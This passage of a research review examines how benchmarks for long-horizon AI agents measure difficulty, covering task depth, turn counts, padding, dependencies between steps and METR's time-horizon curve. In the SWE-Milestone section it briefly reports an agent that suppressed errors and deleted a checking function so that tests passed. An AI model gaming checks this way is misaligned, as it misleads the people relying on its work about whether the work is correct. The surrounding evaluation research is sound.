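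4. If two attempts fail, the evaluators move up to the next cap. The smallest cap under which an attempt passes is the estimate for that model.
5. A second model tries the caps below that estimate. If it passes under one of them, the lower number becomes the task's depth.

Suppose the first model passes a task in seven turns without a cap, fails when capped at one turn, and passes when capped at two. The second model then tries the task in one turn. If it passes, the task's depth is one, even though the first model took seven turns without a cap.

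The two measuring models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, which are cheap to run and do well on terminal tasks. The method works only if the models merge their commands when told to, so Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks. One kind had ten independent steps. In another, each step needed the answer to the previous one, but all the steps were written out in a plain file from the start. A script can finish either kind in two or three turns, and both models passed all 12 runs under a three-turn cap. The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none because it went through the steps one or two turns at a time, so using it would have produced a measure of the amount of work rather than depth. As a control, the researchers encrypted each step's instructions with the answer to the step before, and no model passed a six-step version of that task in three turns.

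### The audit of six datasets

Huang and colleagues applied the procedure to 734 tasks from six existing datasets. AI pipelines generated four of the datasets (TMax, FACET, SETA and RST), mainly to supply large numbers of training tasks. People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reviewed those in TerminalWorld-Verified, which come from recordings of real terminal sessions. A task counted as solved if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed it in at least one of two uncapped runs. All the medians and percentages below cover only solved tasks.

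| Dataset | Source | Solved / sampled | Median work (lines) | Median turns without a cap | Median depth | Passed within 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | AI | 94 / 100 | 58 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| FACET | AI | 53 / 210 | 204 | 7 | 2 | 92% |
| SETA | AI | 91 / 100 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| RST | AI | 58 / 200 | 119 | 7 | 2 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | People | 37 / 39 | 44 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
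| TerminalWorld-Verified | People | 68 / 85 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The agent finished 278 of the 296 solved synthetic tasks (94%) within three turns. In TMax and SETA, it finished nearly nine in ten in a single turn, so it wrote every command before seeing any output.

The pipelines had mostly added work rather than difficulty. The median synthetic task took 68 lines and the median human-made one took 17, but only 6% of the synthetic tasks needed five turns or more, compared with 10% of the human-made ones. RST is the clearest example. Its pipeline extends each task over several rounds, changing the environment and rewriting the instructions each time. Its tasks are the deepest of the synthetic ones, yet almost four in five passed within three turns.

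The human-made tasks weren't much deeper, though. The median solved task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard test of terminal agents, also passed in one turn. Writing tasks by hand evidently doesn't reliably produce depth either.

A task that an agent can pass in one turn can still be a good test of programming. When an agent had only one turn, it wrote about twice as much text as it did with no turn limit, but the number of command lines hardly changed across turn limits. Instead of observing what the computer did, the agent worked out beforehand what it would probably do. But a task like this gives little information about whether an agent can sustain a long interaction, which is usually what evaluators want long tasks to measure.

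### Why turn counts mislead

Dataset makers often cite the number of turns as evidence that their tasks are long or demanding. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11.86 turns and describes the runs as "relatively long-horizon", but the median depth of the solved tasks is two.

Reported turn counts for TMax vary widely. Huang and colleagues list its published average as 16.3 turns. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, now report 31.5 and say that their data requires significantly more turns than most other datasets. Shi and colleagues give 11.14. Huang and colleagues' own passing runs averaged 5.8, counting only the shortest one on each task. The dataset seems to have changed between some of these measurements, since Shi and colleagues count 15,000 tasks and Ivison and colleagues count 13,565. The measurements also used different models and harnesses. On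 88 solved TMax tasks with public Gemini runs, Gemini took a median of eight turns, and the median depth was one.

The same thing happens on much longer tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models in the same type of harness. Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 68, DeepSeek V4 Pro 147 and MiniMax M3 218. Each median covers only the tasks that model solved, so the comparison is rough, but the nearly fourfold spread suggests that working style affects the number of steps a good deal. The number of tokens also depends on the harness. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very large software projects, found that the median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

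Tasks that take about the same number of turns can differ widely in difficulty. Ivison and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 250 tasks from each of several datasets. The model passed 92% of its attempts at tasks from Endless Terminals and 54% at tasks from TerminalTraj, though the average number of turns was similar (15.7 and 15.1). *CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its own tasks with those of CLI-Gym, in which the agent repairs a broken software installation. The median CLI-Gym run had more steps (28 against 21), but the model wrote less reasoning (4,000 tokens against 5,300). An agent repairing an installation often runs commands to see whether things work yet, and much of that takes little thought.

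### Does depth predict difficulty?

Huang and colleagues tested whether agents fail more often on deeper tasks, using the 105 solved human-made tasks, for which results from many other models are public. They ranked the tasks by pass rate, depth and work, removed from the first two rankings whatever the work ranking could predict, and correlated what was left. With work held fixed, deeper tasks had lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.31 across both datasets and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone. The correlation was −0.29 on 52 deeper tasks that the researchers had built themselves.

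The correlation between turn count and pass rate was +0.06 when depth was held fixed, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.26. An evaluator who already knows a task's depth therefore seems to gain little by also learning how many turns an agent took. The test for depth held work fixed instead, so the two tests aren't directly equivalent. This result also doesn't rule out a relationship between turn count and difficulty when depth is unknown.

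Terminal-Bench 2.0 includes human ratings of each task as easy, medium or hard, and these agreed with the depth estimates. Nine of the 11 sampled tasks rated hard needed at least two turns, compared with eight of the 28 rated easy or medium. By contrast, the difficulty labels that AI pipelines attached to their tasks barely correlated with pass rates, with coefficients between −0.07 and −0.11.

Still, depth is only a modest predictor. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the remaining variation in the ranking. Most of the tasks have a depth between one and three, so the result depends heavily on small differences in depth.

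Huang and colleagues split the human-made tasks into four groups, according to whether their work and depth were high or low. They gave each task a percentile for its pass rate within its dataset, where a lower number means a harder task. Tasks high in both work and depth averaged 0.29, while the other three groups averaged between 0.53 and 0.59. Tasks with a lot of work but little depth, or a lot of depth but little work, were therefore about as hard as tasks low in both.

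These comparisons are between different tasks, and deep tasks may differ from shallow ones in other ways, such as requiring trickier code. If a model's first attempt at a difficult script contains a bug, the model needs another turn to read the error and fix it. That raises the estimated depth, even though a perfect strategy would have written the script correctly the first time. Difficult code could therefore raise the estimated depth and lower the pass rate without the task requiring any more observation. Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that would help, in which the evaluator builds shallow and deep versions of a task, with separate stages that are about equally easy for the agent.

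### Work can matter more outside the terminal

Scores on other benchmarks fall steeply as tasks grow, but the longer tasks differ in more than the amount of work. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 business tasks in five sizes, measured by the number of tokens that a reference program exchanged with its tools. From the smallest size to the largest, the share of subgoals that five models completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. The dependencies grow with the workload by design, so the result can't show which of the two caused the decline.

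The failed runs suggest that the number of jobs caused some of the trouble. The reference program completed every task by following fixed rules. At the largest size, in more than half of the failed runs that ended with a submitted answer, the agent stopped early, having met less than a quarter of the subgoals and used less than half of its allowed tool calls. A long list of manageable jobs can therefore reveal that an agent gives up too soon, even if none of the jobs requires a new skill.

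*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lengthens the tasks in its HORIZON benchmark in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps between existing ones, and breadth extension joins independent tasks together. The paper describes breadth extension as better suited to its web and robot tasks, and depth extension as better suited to its operating-system and database tasks. Success collapsed earlier on the web and robot tasks, which suggests that adding independent work can make a task harder.

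The four domains differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the interface probably matters. A terminal agent can pack a hundred operations into one script, while a robot has to make its movements one at a time and a web agent often has to load one page before it can click through to the next. Huang and colleagues' finding that extra work alone adds no difficulty comes from terminal tasks and may not apply where an agent can't batch its actions.

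### Limits of the depth estimates

Depth is a property of the task, but its estimate also depends on the models used to measure it. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate on 40 of the 160 existing tasks that Huang and colleagues gave it. Of the 40 tasks that had needed five turns or more with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone, 11 dropped below five. A third model would probably have lowered some estimates further. A task can also become shallower over time, because a future model may start with information about a software quirk that current models have to discover during the task.

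The audit can also make a task look shallower than it is under the formal definition. That definition uses the worst case across all possible starting states, but the evaluators tested only one. An agent that correctly guessed a default setting would pass in one turn, even if it should have checked it.

A greater concern is that 333 of the 734 tasks have no depth estimate because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed them both times. These include three quarters of the FACET tasks. Some may be the deepest tasks, and others may be broken. Huang and colleagues point out that the average run was still short with unsolved tasks included, at 10 turns on FACET and 12 on RST. But an agent can submit a wrong answer early on a deep task, so a short failed run is weak evidence that the task is shallow. The researchers also favoured tasks that some model had already passed, and left out any that needed graphics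 processors or large downloads. The 94% figure therefore applies to fairly light tasks that a current model can solve.

Unreliable success could also distort the estimates. If an agent only sometimes passes a task, it may fail both attempts even when the cap is high enough, and the task will look deeper than it is. To check this, Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that the first model had passed in both uncapped runs. The correlation between depth and pass rate on the human-made tasks strengthened to −0.43.

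The harness itself adds depth. The audit's harness waits at most 60 seconds before returning control to the agent, so a ten-minute installation takes about ten turns. It also cuts long outputs to 10,000 bytes, which can force the agent to read a file in pieces. Only 11 of the 105 solved human-made tasks needed five turns or more, and agents spent some of those turns waiting for slow commands or reading long outputs. They spent other turns recovering from misleading version defaults, old command formats and truncated files, which is much closer to what an evaluator would want a deep task to test.

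### How padding misleads in either direction

Padding consists of required steps that make a task longer without demanding more of the ability being tested. The same padding can make the task look harder or the agent look more capable, depending on how the agent handles those steps. The following example illustrates this with invented figures.

A task might have one difficult step that would take a skilled person an hour, and an agent might pass it 60% of the time. If the benchmark maker adds twenty routine steps that would take a person nine minutes each, they add three hours of work, and the task counts as four hours.

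If the agent does the routine steps one by one, with a separate 2% risk of ruining the task at each, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.98^20, or about 40%. The task looks harder, although the difficult step is unchanged. If the agent instead writes one script for all twenty steps, and the script works 98% of the time, the chance is 0.6 × 0.98, or about 59%. That is almost the same pass rate as before, although the task is now four hours long.

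The effect on the time horizon is easiest to see if one imagines a whole suite of such tasks. With a slope β of 1, the curve that Kwa and colleagues fit gives a 50% horizon of

h = t × p / (1 − p)

where *t* is the human time and *p* the success rate.

| Version of the task | Human time | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult step alone | 1 hour | 60% | 1.5 hours |
| Twenty routine steps, 5% risk at each | 4 hours | 22% | 1.1 hours |
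| Twenty routine steps, 2% risk at each | 4 hours | 40% | 2.7 hours |
| Routine steps in one script that works 98% of the time | 4 hours | 59% | 5.7 hours |

The agent is equally good at the difficult step in every row, but its horizon ranges from about one hour to almost six. In the third row, the pass rate falls by a third, which suggests a harder task, yet the horizon nearly doubles. With these numbers, padding lengthens the horizon whenever the risk of failure at each routine step is below about 4%.

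Padding can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent passes the difficult step 70% of the time but does the routine steps one by one, at a 2% risk each. It completes the padded task 47% of the time, so it scores lower than the weaker agent, which writes a script. Knowing when to write a script is a useful skill, but an evaluator could test it in a few minutes with a task made only of routine steps.

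Timing real people partly avoids this problem. A skilled person paid for speed would probably write a script too, so the measured human time would be well below four hours. An estimate that adds nine minutes for every step doesn't account for that shortcut.

METR's rule that the labour must be serial should also help. The longer tasks in METR's suite are meant to follow it, according to *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The rule would exclude a task padded with twenty unrelated chores, but it might not exclude one in which each chore uses the result of the last, because that task looks serial to a person. But agents finished such a chain with a script in Huang and colleagues' calibration test. A turn cap would reveal this padding, because an agent that can script the chores should need only a turn or two more for the padded task than for the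 difficult step alone.

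## When do dependencies between steps test anything?

A chain of steps tests more than the separate steps only if something that happens early changes what the agent should do later. In the database migration, for example, every later stage has to fit the schema the agent chose, and anyone doing that job would face the same dependency. Other dependencies exist only because a benchmark's author joined the steps together, or because of how the verifier grades them. These artificial dependencies can lower a score as much as real ones without requiring any further ability.

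One way to tell whether a dependency comes from the work itself or from the benchmark is to imagine the same work outside the benchmark. If a person could do the steps in any order, or succeed at the second after failing the first, the benchmark created the dependency.

### How benchmarks create dependencies

The simplest way to lengthen a task is to join unrelated jobs. One task in HORIZON, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues' *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, asks a web agent what customers think of a brush, what the latest cancelled order cost and what the latest pending order cost. Answering one question doesn't help with the others. An agent that gets each right 80% of the time would get all three right only 51% of the time.

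A benchmark can also withhold instructions until the agent passes a check. If two agents can each do all but one of six stages, the one that can't do the first stage completes nothing, while the one that can't do the last completes five sixths of the task. Withholding instructions also prevents the agent from planning ahead and forces it to spend at least one turn per stage. The encrypted control task of Huang and colleagues is an extreme case, since each step needs only one short command. Some real work resembles this. A client may change the requirements halfway through, and a server produces no logs until somebody starts it.

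All-or-nothing grading links steps that have no other connection. If a sound solution has an independent 1% chance of failing each of 50 checks, it passes all of them only 61% of the time. All-or-nothing grading is reasonable for a job that is worthless unless complete, but a report with one wrong column heading is still mostly useful.

An artificial dependency is hardest to spot when a later stage accepts only the state that the reference solution would have left. Peng and colleagues point out that a valid solution to one stage may not fit a later checkpoint built from a different solution. For example, an agent might store dates in a new table where the original programmers added a column. Its design works, but it fails the next stage's tests because they require the column. The score then partly measures how closely the agent imitates the original programmers, which favours a model trained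 on the project's history. Benchmarks built from real projects are especially prone to this problem. *SWE-Chain* (2026), for example, asks agents to upgrade software packages through successive versions and derives each specification from the differences between two releases.

### ChainSWE: fixing bugs in one's own code

Evaluators can measure how much an agent's earlier work affects its later work by comparing how it does when it starts from a clean state and when it starts from the state it left behind. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChainSWE* with 304 real bug reports from 54 Python projects. They arranged the reports in historical order into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long. Within each chain, the original fixes overlapped somewhat in the files, functions or classes they changed.

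In the clean condition, the agent starts each bug from a repository that contains the correct fixes for all earlier ones. In the inherited condition, it starts from its own earlier edits, whether or not they worked. Across seven models, each with three ways of managing the conversation history, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in the clean condition and 36.5% in the inherited one. Letting them keep their conversation from earlier bugs raised the inherited rate only to 36.9%.

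The later bugs were not harder in themselves, as the results for the three-bug chains show:

| Model | Starting state | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Clean | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Inherited | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Clean | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Inherited | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Clean | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
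| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Inherited | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

The results for whole chains are much weaker evidence that agents struggle to build on their own work. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains from clean states and in 17.0% from inherited ones. The clean figure is in effect a product baseline, because it is the share of chains in which every separate attempt succeeded. The horizon residual is therefore only ln(20/17), or about 0.16, and compounding accounts for about nine tenths of the loss on whole chains.

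The two results are compatible because most of the per-bug drop comes after the agent has already missed a bug. An agent that had fixed every bug so far did nearly as well on the next one as it would have from a clean state. After a miss, the agent starts the next bug in a repository that still contains the old fault. The next bug's regression tests, which check that existing features still work, come from the project's real history. They may cover behaviour that the missed fix should have introduced, so one mistake can count as two or three failures.

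Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs and found that in 318 of them (48%), the same agent had solved the same bug from the clean state. Some of those 318 failures must be due to chance differences between runs. When the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as too much.

An agent creates a real dependency between steps when it changes more code than it needs to. In the amaranth project, the original fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. A human colleague working with that code would have had the same trouble.

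Changing too little is harder to judge. In the MONAI project, the original fix changed five files, but the bug report named only two. The agent edited those two, and a later test failed because it relied on changes to the other three. A careful engineer might have guessed that more files needed work, but could not have known what a future test would require. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden requirements explain "a small portion" of the failures. The portion could be larger, given how many cases involve changing too little, but we could only find out by reading the individual bug reports.

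Chain selection probably widened the gap too. Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could solve more than half of its bugs from clean states. This excluded chains that were too hard to be informative, but they didn't filter for difficulty in the inherited condition.

### SWE-Milestone: why a large gap isn't yet proof

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported gap between scores from clean and inherited states. It divides the recent history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development, with 109 dependencies between them. Leading models scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from the project's own code. When they worked through the milestones on one continuously changing codebase, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet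 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Even an agent with no special weakness on long work would score lower in the continuous setting. As with the four repairs, an agent that completes each of four linked milestones 80% of the time would complete the whole chain only 41% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore want to combine the separate results along the dependency graph before treating the gap as a long-horizon failure.

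That calculation would be difficult, because the scores aren't success rates. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues compute

recall = new tests passed / new tests required

precision = (new tests passed + 1) / (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

and take the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The apache/dubbo milestones have on average about one new test and 6,924 old ones. If an agent passes the one new test but five old tests fail, its recall is 100%, its precision is 2/7 and its score is 44%. The broken tests may go back to a mistake several milestones earlier. As long as it remains unrepaired, the same mistake can lower one score after another, even if the agent does all its later work correctly.

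The independent scores are also partly a result of the benchmark's design. Annotators ran a strong coding agent on each milestone in isolation, looked at the tests it failed and added missing information to the specification. They repeated this for several rounds, until leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. The revisions made the tasks fairer and had a modest effect on scores, shifting them by about five points in the first round and at most two in the second. The annotators also replayed the continuous version to find gaps, but they describe no similar target score for it.

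The continuous version also has an artificial constraint. When an agent submits a milestone, the next ones unlock whether or not its code passes, and the agent can't revise what it submitted. Programmers usually find out that something has broken through a failed test or a complaint, and can go back to fix it.

Still, Deng and colleagues found a pattern that arithmetic alone doesn't explain. As the work continued, agents kept passing tests of new features at a nearly steady rate, but regressions accumulated in features that had already worked. In the nushell project, one agent had to make the program report an error when certain commands appeared outside a loop. The agent instead suppressed those errors almost everywhere and deleted the function that checked for loops. The tests passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error, but anyone adding a later feature that needed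 the deleted function would have to restore it. Only a test that continues from the agent's own code could reveal the extra work such a shortcut creates.

It is uncertain how often real projects depend on such links. For one scikit-learn release, a human annotator identified 19 dependencies between milestones and rated only two as strong, meaning that the later work would fail without the earlier work. The automatic pipeline identified 14 and rated eight as strong. However, the pipeline kept only 201 of the 373 commits (recorded code changes) that the annotator covered, and it tended to drop isolated ones. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering may favour work with many dependencies.

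### HORIZON: what broke, and why the labels don't explain it

HORIZON, from April 2026, starts with short tasks and extends them by depth or by breadth. At extension level *s*, the intrinsic horizon H* (the minimum number of actions) becomes

depth: H*(s) = H* of the original task + Δ(s)

breadth: H*(s) = the sum of H* over *s* separate tasks + ε(s)

Here Δ(s) is the number of actions inserted into the task, and ε(s) is the overhead of coordinating several jobs, such as checking that stacking one pair of blocks hasn't knocked over another. In the operating-system tasks, each level of depth typically adds one or two permission checks. A perfect agent can't skip these checks, but it could often put them all in one script. So the same scale counts inserted checks in one domain and unrelated jobs in another, and neither necessarily makes a later decision depend on an earlier result.

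Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks and collected over 3,100 runs in web navigation, operating systems, databases and robotics. In each domain, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The robot agents had the steepest decline. Over four levels, GPT-5-mini's success fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

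If two independent jobs each succeeded 93% of the time, both would succeed 86% of the time, so the fall to 41% is much larger than compounding alone would produce. However, the robot agent had to write its entire plan before the simulator moved anything, so the longer tasks tested planning without feedback from each movement. The percentages are also consistent with only nine tasks per level, each run three times.

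Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. Four concern the course of a run (trouble with the environment, misread instructions, planning errors and accumulated mistakes) and account for 72.5% of the labels. The other three, memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions, account for 27.5%. A language model assigned the labels. On a pilot set of 40 runs, it agreed well with one human annotator (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human annotators agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61).

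Agreement between readers shows that they describe a run in similar ways, but they may still be wrong about the cause. In one run, an agent put laundry detergent on a wish list, correctly found the cost of a cancelled order, and then went back to add the detergent again. A reader could call this forgetting or bad planning. To find out which, an evaluator would have to change something, such as by showing the agent a list of finished jobs, and see whether the error disappeared.

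The labels can't show that length caused a failure either. The agent with the three shopping questions failed at its first move, when it went to an address that returned an error page and kept trying the same address. It could have done that with a single question. The paper concludes that planning and memory problems become dominant as tasks get longer and that larger models alone are unlikely to solve them. The runs are consistent with that, but HORIZON tested no remedies and used only two models, one of them a small version of GPT-5.

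### Building tasks in which later steps need earlier results

Huang and colleagues tried to build real dependence between steps into their tasks. They selected 136 software environments, and an AI agent worked inside each one to generate a task of up to six segments. For each segment, the agent wrote an instruction, carried it out, and then wrote the reference solution and checks based on what the software had done. This produced 105 accepted tasks at about $1.08 each.

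Each segment contains at least one key step, where the usual approach goes wrong in that environment. The next segment has to use something that exists only once the key step is done. The checks test how the running software behaves instead of looking for particular settings, so solutions other than the reference can pass. A check might send a request to a server or make a program load a plugin.

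In one task, the agent has to build a plugin that connects a Linux computer to a private network, make it work with the installed version of another program, package it so that it can be unpacked elsewhere, and then move the whole installation. Copying the plugin into the directory for the right version appears to succeed. But the other program looks for plugins in its own directory unless it receives the full path, so the agent has to try loading the plugin to find out whether it works. Later, a plain archive of the files unpacks without an error, but the files work elsewhere only after the agent changes the absolute paths recorded in them.

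These tasks were far deeper than existing ones. The 54 that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved, out of 105, had a median depth of 40 turns. The software alone did not produce this depth. For 35 of the tasks, the depth of an older task from the same environment could also be measured, and 26 of those older tasks needed only one turn.

Delivering the instructions one segment at a time might have created the depth, so the researchers merged all the segments of each of 25 tasks into a single instruction. They report that depth did not fall in 17 tasks (68%), but that count includes nine that the model could no longer solve within the original number of turns. Those nine don't show that depth stayed the same, since the model may have failed because a long combined instruction is harder to follow. Of the 16 tasks the model did solve, eight kept their depth and eight became shallower. Seven of the eight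 shallower tasks dropped by only one step on the list of turn caps, for instance from 40 to 20, so they probably remained deep by the standards of other datasets.

A second check tested whether segments depend on each other. The researchers removed the key step from one segment of the reference solution and then ran the next segment as written. The next segment failed in 421 of 500 cases, or 84.2%. When they skipped the previous segment entirely, 462 of 501 failed. The segments therefore do depend on each other, at least for the reference solution. But the check doesn't measure how much skill the dependency requires, because a fixed script fails whenever a file it expects is missing, while an agent might notice the gap and fill it.

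### What the model results show

Six models attempted the tasks, with two runs per task. A run stopped at the first segment it failed.

| Model | Passed the whole task | Average share of segments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% |

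Among runs that reached a given segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it 88% of the time on average and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, these rates become 47% and 16% (0.88^6 and 0.74^6, apart from rounding). Huang and colleagues present this as an example of small differences compounding, but the calculation can't test whether compounding explains the failures. The per-segment rate is the geometric mean of the success rates at the six stages of the full run, so raising it to the sixth power always gives the overall success rate. A test would require running each segment separately from a clean state, which the reference solutions could supply.

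The failed runs do show agents not checking results. In a task on Pacemaker, which manages clusters of servers, GPT-6 Luna had to carry out five operations in order and save a log. It sent all five commands at once. The first stopped to ask for confirmation and took the commands after it as input, so the log came out in the wrong order, and the model submitted the segment without reading the output. GPT-6 Luna submitted failing work within three turns in 18% of its runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 20%.

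Other failures were serious mainly because of the test's format. In 13% of its runs, GLM-5.3-Flash broke the terminal session, often with a setting that closes the session as soon as any command fails. This ended the run, so the model couldn't attempt the remaining segments. A person would usually open a new terminal and carry on.

### Do engineered surprises represent ordinary work?

Surprises do occur in practice. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which configuration and version details were a common cause of failures in deployed systems, and their plugin task resembles problems system administrators face. But every segment of their tasks contains a surprise by design, and an AI judge favoured environments with uncommon software. The agents also had no network access, so they couldn't look up documentation or search for an error message as an administrator would.

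The tasks therefore measure how well an agent copes with repeated surprises in unfamiliar software. Nobody has measured how often such surprises occur in a typical administrator's work, so we can't infer from the results what share of that work the agent could do. Researchers could estimate the frequency from recordings of people at work, by counting how often an output forced them to change their plan, and then weight the tasks to match. If most days involve one surprise rather than six, a 47% pass rate understates how useful the agent would be.

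Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other tasks. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,272 runs from their tasks. Its pass rate rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4% to 9.1% on another terminal benchmark, both of which give all their instructions at once. However, both pass rates started very low, and training on almost any successful terminal work might have helped. A comparison with the same amount of training on shallow tasks would show whether the dependencies mattered.

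Which steps are surprising also depends on who is doing the task. The generating agent selected steps that went wrong when it tried them, so the tasks partly reflect gaps in one model's knowledge. Among people, an engineer who has packaged that plugin before might finish much faster than an equally skilled newcomer.

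## Does human completion time show how hard a task is for AI?

METR's time horizon uses human completion time to measure how hard a task is for an AI. If completion time is a poor measure of that difficulty, an agent's horizon can grow a lot while its ability hardly changes.

### The assumption in METR's curve

The curve that METR fits to each agent's results is easier to examine after taking logarithms of both sides:

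log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task's human time, *h* the agent's 50% horizon and β the slope. The formula treats log *h* as the agent's ability and log *t* as the task's difficulty, and only the gap between them matters. It assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by the same number, 2^β. If β is 1, the odds halve between a one-minute task and a two-minute task, just as they do between an 8-hour task and a 16-hour task.

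Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original study, explained in METR's January note that the team chose such a simple curve because they wanted a method people could easily understand, and because the suite had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

But a straight line lets results on very short tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) showed this in a research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When Barry altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record had improved. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures on them make the fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. The suite had no tasks over 30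 hours that could have corrected this.

Barry then tried other curves. The reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the error in METR's 80% horizons at an order of magnitude, far more than any of Barry's curves suggests. The 80% figures are not very useful when estimates of their error differ this much.

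One of the simplest alternatives best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks. It gives all AIs the same slope β instead of estimating a separate one for each. But it still treats log human time as difficulty, so researchers can't use it to test whether the two rise together. To test that, they need an estimate of difficulty that isn't based on human time.

### Item-response theory

Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods used in educational testing, can estimate difficulty using only a record of who passed what. Suppose a class takes an exam and nobody has rated the questions. A question that only the best students get right is probably hard, and a student who gets hard questions right is probably good. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that together make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

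In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each student has one ability, α, and each question has one difficulty, θ:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − θ

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every ability and difficulty would not change these probabilities.

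The same method works with AIs in place of students and tasks in place of questions. If most AIs pass a task that takes people four hours, but only the best pass one that takes people 20 minutes, the 20-minute task gets the higher difficulty.

An ability score of 1.7 on an item-response scale means little to most readers. METR instead reports how long humans take to complete tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian call this "capability anchoring" and note that the Lexile Framework, a measure of reading ability, uses a similar idea. METR's curve is an item-response model in which each task's difficulty is fixed in advance as the logarithm of its human completion time.

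### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that restriction and refitted METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their simpler model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach amounts to assuming that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall. All 26 AIs share the same spline. Barry had already tried splines, but with a separate one for each AI, and they predicted no better than the straight line. Pooling the AIs probably made the difference, because there is much more data to fix the shape of a single curve.

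Their fuller model also estimates a difficulty for each task:

θ = f(log₂ t) + an effect of the task's family + the task's own deviation

METR's suite has 79 families, which are groups of similar tasks. This version allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs on the same task to agree, so eight identical results don't count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

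The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one.

An increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same on METR's chart as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. But to extend its horizon, an AI needs enough extra ability to match the added difficulty, and tasks get only a little harder between 3 and 30 minutes. The table illustrates this with invented difficulties of 0 for a 3-minute task, 0.2 for a 30-minute task and 2.2 for a 5-hour task, with β set to 1.

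| AI's 50% horizon | Ability | Passes 3-minute tasks | Passes 30-minute tasks | Passes 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 2.2 | 90% | 88% | 50% |

The first two AIs are almost equally good at everything, although one has ten times the horizon of the other. The third is much better than both. A straight line would split the 2.2 units of difficulty evenly between the two tenfold steps and wrongly predict that the weakest AI passes only 25% of 30-minute tasks.

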